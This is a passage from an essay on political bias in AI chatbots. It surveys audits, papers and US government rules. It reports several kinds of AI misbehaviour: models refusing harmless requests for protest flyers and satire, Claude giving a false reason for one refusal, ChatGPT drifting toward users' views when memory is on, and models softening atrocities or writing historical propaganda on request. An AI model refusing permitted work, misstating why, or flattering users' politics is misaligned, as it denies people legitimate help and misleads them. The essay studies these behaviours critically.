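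The base version of OLMo already leaned in the same direction as the finished chatbot, and the correlation between model and text rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. In this one model family, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing lean.

Attitudes to foreign countries may arise differently. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers. They wrote scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less so. Their main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually answered both questions consistently.

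Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Post-training changed Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the most. When China was one of the two countries, the base version gave China's side a probability of roughly 46%, and the chat version roughly 95%. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from the developer's home country, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, and only Qwen clearly favoured China afterwards.

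Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates national bias, which seems to contradict the result for OLMo. The subject may explain the difference. The web has many arguments about welfare and migration but none about an invented air incident between China and Indonesia, so a base model has less to repeat about the incident. Base models are also bad at answering forced-choice questions. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that theirs may have had preferences this format didn't reveal, and Ceron and colleagues also got weaker signals from base models.

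Post-training also teaches models to avoid taking sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models with politicians' social media posts. Google's Gemma gave neutral answers 3% of the time as a base model and 22% as a chatbot. The share rose from 0% to 11% for Llama and from 5% to 16% for Qwen.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) examines what underlies such neutrality by adding patterns to a model's activations. When researchers added a pattern for a political position, the base model's writing on political subjects shifted towards that position, while the chat version still produced balanced text. Both versions gave ordinary advice when prompted about cooking steak. The paper concludes that post-training leaves partisan structure intact inside the model and only stops it from affecting the text.

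The shift in the internal partisan score is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The score depends only on the added pattern, so it had to move by the same amount in both versions. The difference in the writing is more persuasive, but a chatbot needs to represent partisan positions to describe them fairly, so the balanced text may conceal nothing more than knowledge of what partisans say.

### Audits of the chatbots people use

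In June, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions about American politics for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. The Decoder identifies this model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Google's Gemini included both sides more than 90% of the time.

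Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Arya, a model from the right-wing social media site Gab, used left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, although Gab says it built Arya with "conservative principles". OpenAI and Google told the Post they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run before the Swedish election of September 2026. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. They requested each text in three versions: one in favour of the proposal, one against it and one with no side specified. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish, which another language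 model sorted by how far each supported the proposal. The researchers had not yet finished checking this sorting against human judgements.

OpenAI's model was the most neutral of the six. When the prompt stated no direction, it wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Every model was narrowly closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

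Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), it scored 1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported. In a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, co-author Moa Johansson linked this to Elon Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views. Even so, Grok was about as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the main centre-right party.

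The measure of closeness can make a balanced model appear to lean toward a party. Parties score −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, while a model that writes balanced text scores 0. It is therefore always one or two points away from every party, and it comes out closest to the party with the mildest positions. The prompts may also have encouraged agreement. The study's example of a prompt without a stated direction requests an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. That may help explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals.

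Neither test included a user's earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit that did, using the accounts of 160 Americans in the last days before the November midterms. A browser extension sent each election question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to 3 (favouring the Republicans).

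With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved about a tenth of a point towards the user's own party. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary and few users would notice so small a change, but moving towards each user's side looks more like flattery than trolling, since a troll would try to annoy Democrats and Republicans alike.

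### Refusing to criticise a government

A chatbot can also show bias by refusing a request. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models by asking them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found that the models refused 14% of requests about five places where people can freely criticise the government, such as Chile and the United Kingdom, and 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, including China and Thailand.

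The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about the freer places and 59% about the others, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Claude made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't make such a flyer about Xi "or any other political leader", which its flyers against Trump contradict.

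Caution seems to explain these refusals better than sympathy for repressive governments does. When the Oversight Board asked models whether a user should support a government, those that answered were less likely to say yes for the restrictive countries. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests there, often because of the danger to protesters.

The caution also doesn't simply follow each country's laws. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other four free places. The Board couldn't tell whether the caution came from training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions.

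### Why the audits give different pictures

The sharpest conflict is between the Post's result for OpenAI and the Swedish one. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, and they differed in language, subject and length. Anthropic objected to the Post that people don't normally use its chatbot with a 30-word limit, which leaves little room for a second argument. But Gemini included both sides under the same limit, and a lack of space can't explain why the one argument that fitted was almost always from the left. The limit probably exaggerates how one-sided ChatGPT usually is but fairly indicates which side it presents when it presents only one.

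The audits also place the political centre differently. The Post noted that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. Every country in the European Union has abolished it, so the same answer would hardly count as partisan in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar study of American issues in which all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that political context matters, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States. The same answers could therefore look left-wing in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

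The Princeton figure instead measures how much memory changes an answer. If ChatGPT gave every user much the same left-leaning answer, that figure would still be small. The Oversight Board's refusals show what a chatbot will help someone say, which may differ from the position it takes when asked for one.

### Answers that change with the question

An old objection to the idea that chatbots hold these positions is that their answers change too easily. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The models tended to choose particular letters, such as A, whatever the option said. When the researchers shuffled the options to adjust for this, the answers were close to random. Random answers can still look political, because a model that picks evenly between two options appears to match whichever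 group of people is most evenly divided.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls, but left open whether the liberal lean of its chat models would appear outside multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Paul Röttger, later a co-author of the Swedish study, and other researchers found that models often answered the Political Compass test differently when the prompt no longer forced them to pick an option. Small changes in wording also altered their answers.

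Newer models still have this problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* found 61% agreement between answers to differently worded prompts for the base version of Gemma, and only 50% for the chat version. Much of this inconsistency came from neutral and unsure answers. Without them, agreement was about 68% for both versions of Gemma, and for Qwen it was higher in the chat version (70%) than in the base version (63%). So the chatbots often alternated between taking a side and declining to, rather than changing sides, but a good deal of real disagreement remained.

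Some of the older evidence is less relevant to politics than it seems. The American Community Survey mostly collects facts such as age, income and housing. A language model has no age or income, so a random answer to such questions is about as good as any other. A model that answers them randomly can still reliably oppose restrictive migration policy.

Averaging also answers part of the objection, because random answers wouldn't produce a lasting lean. A single reply may depend on the wording, but the answers from the chat version of OLMo stayed on the same side of most policies across thousands of replies and many wordings. When Schaul repeated each question five times, the balance between left and right stayed fairly stable. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok changed much in response to shifts in Washington politics.

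Chatbots will argue either side on request, but this also isn't a sign of instability, since a professional speechwriter might do the same without changing their opinions. In the Swedish study, models told to argue against a proposal did so at least 97% of the time, and models told to argue for one did so 83% to 93% of the time.

### Opinions that belong to no group

A chatbot's political lean could be stable and still not match anyone's beliefs well. *Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models can stand in for people in opinion polls. It found that the models gave a narrow and often wrong range of answers on each topic, and that the direction of the error varied randomly between topics. Many critics had expected the models to favour one social group, such as educated liberals.

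Boelaert and colleagues use the term "machine bias" for a pattern they found, in which a model's errors lean towards different social groups on different topics and its answers on each topic vary little. In an invented example, a model answers like a young city-dweller on climate change, a retired churchgoer on crime and a small businessman on pensions, with almost no variation on any of them. Some people give each of these answers, but hardly anyone gives all three. If the model had simply absorbed one group's views, its errors would lean towards that group every time. An earlier abstract of the work, *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), attributes the pattern to the nature of current language models and not only to their training text.

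This is a serious problem for the claim that a chatbot faithfully reproduces the views of, say, Democratic voters. The narrow range probably comes in part from the effect described earlier for period models, where a model that always gives its most likely answer hides the minority view. The same effect could also produce errors in different directions, because different people hold the majority view on different questions.

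The finding doesn't rule out an overall lean. Ceron and colleagues averaged many statements within each policy, so errors in opposite directions would tend to cancel out, leaving any lean shared across the statements. A model can be to the left of the public on average without resembling any actual group of left-wing people. Boelaert and colleagues studied models as substitutes for survey respondents, which is a different task from answering in a chatbot's usual persona.

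On the account of belief given earlier, a persona holds a political view if it reliably takes the same side, for coherent reasons, whoever is listening. Today's chatbots come closest to this on broad questions such as environmental protection. On narrower questions, the evidence of machine bias makes it much less likely that their answers cohere the way a real person's would.

### Language, country and culture

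Party politics covers only some of the values a chatbot expresses. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that training data tends to reflect people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. American Democrats and Republicans might both see no bias in the assumption that adults should choose their own careers and spouses, for instance, so an audit that compares only the two parties would miss it.

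The language of a prompt affects which political values a chatbot expresses. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages, with 11 variations of the prompt. The models gave their most left-wing and libertarian answers in English, and larger models leaned further that way than smaller ones. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from research by Waight and colleagues. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

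Such differences between languages are hard to explain if a chatbot holds one set of beliefs. A bilingual person would normally give the same answer about China in both languages, even if the wording differed. The chatbot's answers are easier to explain if it adopts different personas, since a question in Chinese makes it more likely to write as a Chinese-speaking author would, and the training text contains different opinions in each language. Post-training could also produce these differences if developers checked the chatbot's answers mainly in English.

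The effect of language is uneven, though. Bladon and Bent found that the chat version of Mistral, a French model, went from disfavouring France in English to mildly favouring it in French. But in English it put only 9% of its probability on either of the permitted answers, so that comparison is shaky. Prompts in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China and two away from it, a pattern that could easily be chance.

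A developer's nationality is an equally unreliable guide to a chatbot's political lean. *Do language models favor their home countries?* had four older models rate world leaders on their policies. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Yet it consistently rated French president Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which the final answers left out. Its ratings may therefore combine opinions from largely Western training text with rules added by the developer.

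Post-training doesn't push every model towards the same culture either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines conflicts between a culture's norms and a person's own preferences, such as when a guest wants to refuse food in a place where refusal is rude. The chat version of Llama allowed personal preference more often than its base version did, and Qwen's chat version shifted the same way to a lesser extent. The chat versions of DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm. The paper suggests that training for helpfulness may favour the user's wishes, while training for respectful and appropriate answers may favour custom. If so, a developer could unintentionally change a chatbot's cultural values by training it to be more helpful or respectful.

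## What the distinction changes in judging bias

Knowing whether a chatbot's biased answer is a provocation or repeats a belief someone holds helps determine whether anything went wrong, who is responsible and how to fix it.

### One reply from four models

Suppose that someone asks four models whether women should vote, and each replies that women lack the judgement for it.

The first is a period model trained on texts up to 1913. Its reply comes from those texts, and a historian can search them for the argument. If anti-suffrage writers often made that argument, the model is working as its builders intended. It is a mistake to present the reply as what people in 1913 thought, since many of them disagreed. The people who chose the texts are responsible for whose views the model learned, and whoever opens it to the public is responsible for how users encounter it. A label giving the date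 and sources would help, and so would showing a suffragist's reply from the same model alongside. Most builders leave the prejudice in because training it away would make the model useless to historians of prejudice.

The second is a model that a campaign group has fine-tuned on its own articles about taxes and schools. If some of the articles call for an end to women's suffrage, the model is repeating the group's opinion, and the group is responsible for it. If none do, the reply probably comes from a stereotype the model had already learned about people who write such articles. Similarly, models trained on dry think-tank explanations gave extreme answers that the think tanks would not have published. The group then has a faulty model that misrepresents its members. It should have tested the model on other subjects before releasing it, and it could correct the model with examples of what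 its members say about voting.

The third is a chatbot whose operator has told it to shock people. The instruction makes a hostile persona likely, and the insult comes from the training text, much as in xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts. The chatbot is working as intended, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction. If a user asked for the insult instead, the user shares the blame with the company that published the reply. Deleting the instruction is quick and usually solves the problem, but an operator who wants outrage won't delete it, so the company that supplies the model has to end the operator's access.

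The fourth is a general chatbot with no unusual instructions. Its makers would surely call the reply an error. The user did nothing to cause it, and the company chose the training text, carried out the post-training and wrote the system prompt, so the company is answerable even before it knows the cause. Its staff could ask the question in many wordings to see whether the reply was a fluke. If it wasn't, they could remove the system prompt and then compare the chatbot with its base model. They could narrow the search further by looking for signs of mockery inside the model. A sarcastic persona would suggest joking or absurd answers in the fine-tuning text, and an earnest one would suggest a lopsided mix of opinions. Outsiders can do very little of this, which is another reason to hold the company responsible.

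### What each standard makes of the reply

The 1913 model's reply is correct by the standard of fidelity to sources if the anti-suffrage writers in its training text made that argument. The general chatbot's makers can't use this defence, because they never presented the chatbot as speaking for those writers.

Whether a chatbot matches a population's opinions depends on how often it gives each answer, so a single reply can't settle it. Suppose that 5% of adults in some country think women lack the judgement to vote. A chatbot that matched them perfectly would say the same in 5 of every 100 conversations when asked. That would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but it would be terrible behaviour for an assistant.

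A standard of balance between parties would have required an answer about women's suffrage in 1913 to include the case against it. The same standard allows an answer to omit that case today, because no major party in Britain or the United States opposes women's suffrage.

The main reason stated against women voting is false, whichever model gives it. That weakens the case against, but it can't settle whether women should vote.

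Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that accuracy isn't enough, because people can deceive others using only true facts. For controversial topics, Stray proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side, and the same percentage of each side, should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective. For example, an answer that 65% of each side finds fair is better than one that 80% of one side and 40% of the other find fair. The size of each side doesn't matter, so a tiny group opposed to women's suffrage could have a large effect on the answer if it counted as a side. Somebody must therefore first decide whether the topic is still controversial.

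Bias could also be judged by what users notice. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Because both parties perceived it, the slant is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance. But users who don't already know a subject will rarely notice that an answer has left out an important fact.

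### When repetition conflicts with truth

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) found that omission was the main fault in the history answers they examined. They collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and wrote two short accounts of each, one based on mainstream scholarship and the other on a distortion promoted by a government or an ideological movement. One event was the 1957 explosion of a waste tank in the Urals, which spread radiation over nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

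The researchers turned each event into 11 requests, including ones for a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post, and gave them to five medium-sized models. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each reply was closer to the factual account. On neutral requests, the failure rate ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for a small Mistral model. On requests for the distorted version, it ranged from 80.7% to 96.9%.

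The models rarely repeated the official falsehood outright in response to neutral requests. Such replies made up 4.2% of Mistral's failures, or about 1.3% of all its replies, and a smaller share for the other models. More often, the models softened the facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a state-organised famine as "agricultural difficulties". A model could learn such phrases from official texts or from cautious writers elsewhere, and the reply alone wouldn't show which.

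The study also counts "false balance" as a failure, where a reply treats the factual and distorted accounts as equally valid. Such replies made up 44.7% of the failures for Grok-3-mini, the model that failed least often. Someone judging only by balance would praise them. Truth should take priority over balance where the evidence is clear, as it is for the explosion in the Urals, but historians still argue about some of the other events. Requests for debate arguments are especially hard to judge, because they produced some of the highest failure rates, yet a person preparing for a debate may need both sides.

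Some failures did not match anyone's account of events. When asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model invented a dam breach that killed hundreds of people. Soviet officials never claimed this, so the reply is noise and cannot show whether the model had absorbed their propaganda.

The exact rates are uncertain. No professional historian helped build or judge the test, and most of the sources were in English or from Western scholarship. GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate under neutral requests was 8% according to one judging model and 28% according to another. But the judges' disagreements are too small to explain how much failure rates rose when users asked for the distorted version.

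These results need different remedies. A model that writes propaganda on request is following instructions, and its developer could train it to add a correction or refuse. A model that plays down an atrocity after a neutral request may lack good sources. Replies about Germany and Russia failed only about 12% of the time, and Ortu and colleagues suggest that extensive documentation of Nazi and Stalinist crimes may have helped. For less documented events, adding better texts would probably help more than teaching the model to refuse.

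### How two companies define political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults that a reply can have:

- It dismisses the user's political viewpoint.
- It amplifies the user's slant.
- It presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- It covers one side of a question that has several legitimate sides, when the user hasn't asked for only one.
- It refuses a political request without a good reason.

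To measure these, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions distorted the replies more than strongly worded conservative ones.

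OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. But that total includes replies about subjects like recipes and computer code. If, for example, one reply in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political replies could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

Under this definition, a reply saying that some writers in 1913 thought women lacked the judgement to vote could pass, but the same claim in the chatbot's own voice would count as a fault. Putting a user's phrase in scare quotes can also count as dismissing their view. A model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning and coverage must stay neutral. The score doesn't depend on intent or where the opinion came from, so a chatbot that mocks women and one that earnestly repeats its training text would score the same for the same words.

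Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as a request for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and another for one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. A Claude model judged whether the two replies in each pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
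| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Using a Claude model to grade Claude and its rivals invites suspicion of favouritism. In a check, GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, though the two models could still share a blind spot.

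Even-handedness in this sense doesn't require truth. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against women's suffrage could score full marks, even if the essay against it relied on false claims about women. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but this test doesn't measure that. The test separately records refusals as a possible sign of bias, whereas Ortu and colleagues would welcome a refusal to write propaganda. A model could satisfy both standards by arguing for any tax policy on request and refusing to deny a massacre. Requests that mix policy with disputed facts, such as an essay on whether a country owes reparations for its colonial rule, are much harder to handle this way.

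Anthropic doesn't count intent or source in its scoring either. It does touch on responsibility in a footnote, where it allows businesses that build on Claude to configure the model to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. A business that built the provocative chatbot in the example this way would be responsible for the instructions it gave, and Anthropic would be responsible for what its policy allows.

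Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for a lack of transparency and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions. A shared standard would make scores easier to compare, but it would also spread any mistake in its definition of bias across the industry.

### What the American government requires

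The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, makes developers' intent relevant. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models built on two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them.

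Grok is a test case for the second principle. According to Brookings, an X user asked it in July 2025 what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates. If a model had picked up that opinion from its training text by accident, the principle's ban on intentional encoding wouldn't obviously apply. Musk's change was deliberate, so whether the ban applied would depend on whether users could easily learn of the change.

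The order itself has a partisan element. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" an ideological dogma and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Researchers study both, so a truthful answer about their findings might have to use ideas the order treats as suspect. But the order also describes a real failure, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in images. Google's Gemini had produced such images, possibly because its developers overcorrected for racial bias.

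In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) followed with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask sellers for usage policies, summaries of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, training, content filters, tests for bias and changes made by resellers. These optional questions would help trace an opinion to its cause. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

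At the end of September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, issued a contract clause with a different emphasis. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and whether content is unsolicited depends on what the user asked for, not on what the developer meant. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases biased output. Faulty instructions like Grok's could fall under that rule.

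The original principles remain in force elsewhere. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with them mandatory and supplies model contract language. Two parts of the same government therefore describe political bias differently to their suppliers.

Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering a model against consumers' reasonable expectations may count as deception under consumer law, but a company may be able to avoid this by truthfully disclosing the model's aims. Ordinary technical errors would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law*. A clearly labelled 1913 model would probably be safe under this approach, but a chatbot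 sold as neutral and secretly instructed to provoke women would not.

A regulator could treat a company's correction for bias as an offence. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's warning extends to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which answers are accurate enough. That objection is strongest for disputed political questions. It is weaker for a claim such as women's supposed lack of judgement, though a government that can rule on easy cases may go on to rule on harder ones.

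### Does faithful reproduction excuse an answer?

A builder might defend the 1913 model's reply by comparing it to an anti-suffrage pamphlet in a library. Nobody blames a librarian for the pamphlet's opinions, and removing it would falsify the record. On this view, nobody should blame the model's builders either if it accurately repeats what such pamphlets said.

The comparison has several limits. Readers can judge a pamphlet with its author and date in mind, but the model's reply is a new sentence with no author, addressed to the person who asked. The builders also chose the training texts, and they could have changed the chance of a hostile reply by including more suffragist newspapers or fewer books by opponents. Someone then decided who could use the model. A historian can learn from the reply, but a twelve-year-old who sees it in a homework app may take it as advice.

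If a model faithfully reproduces an argument common in its training texts, and its builders clearly explained what the model was, it would be unfair to accuse them of trolling women or of building a defective model. They may still have been careless about its users. Hostile replies about women are predictable from a 1913 model, so its builders have little excuse for failing to prepare for them. The makers of a general chatbot might not foresee the same replies, but they promised users something better than a record of old opinions, and they must correct such replies once they learn of them.

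The opposite excuse, that nobody meant what the chatbot said, is no better. An operator who builds a chatbot to shock people has chosen to expose them to its insults, even if the operator doesn't believe them.

### Is present-day neutrality only the view of one period?

People who call a period model biased judge it by the standards of their own time. Someone could object that a fair-minded editor in 1913 would have given both sides of the suffrage debate and thought a chatbot that gave only one side was partisan. Readers in 2120 may also find today's balanced answers odd.

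Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but consensus changes. Its test mainly covers current American politics, and the company acknowledges that the importance of political topics is always shifting. OpenAI took its test topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from prominent cultural issues. Both tests measure neutrality in one country at one time, so a high score in 2025 may mean little in 2050.

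But some standards are better than others, and today's is better informed than that of 1913. The claim that women lack the judgement to vote was false then too, and people had evidence against it, because women in New Zealand had been voting for twenty years. We now have more than a century of further elections in many countries to learn from.

The 1913 idea of balance also left people out. British women could not vote for or sit in the parliament that was debating their right to do so. A standard of balance is fairer if it includes the views of the people an answer concerns, and someone in 1913 could have understood that argument, which suffragists were already making.

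This defence is weaker for moral questions on which informed people still disagree after all sides have been heard. A company that treats such a question as settled could easily be following local custom. Companies could make these decisions easier to challenge by publishing a dated list of the questions they treat as settled, with their reasons, and reviewing it regularly. Women's suffrage would be on the list, and readers who disagreed with a less obvious entry could dispute the reasons given for it.
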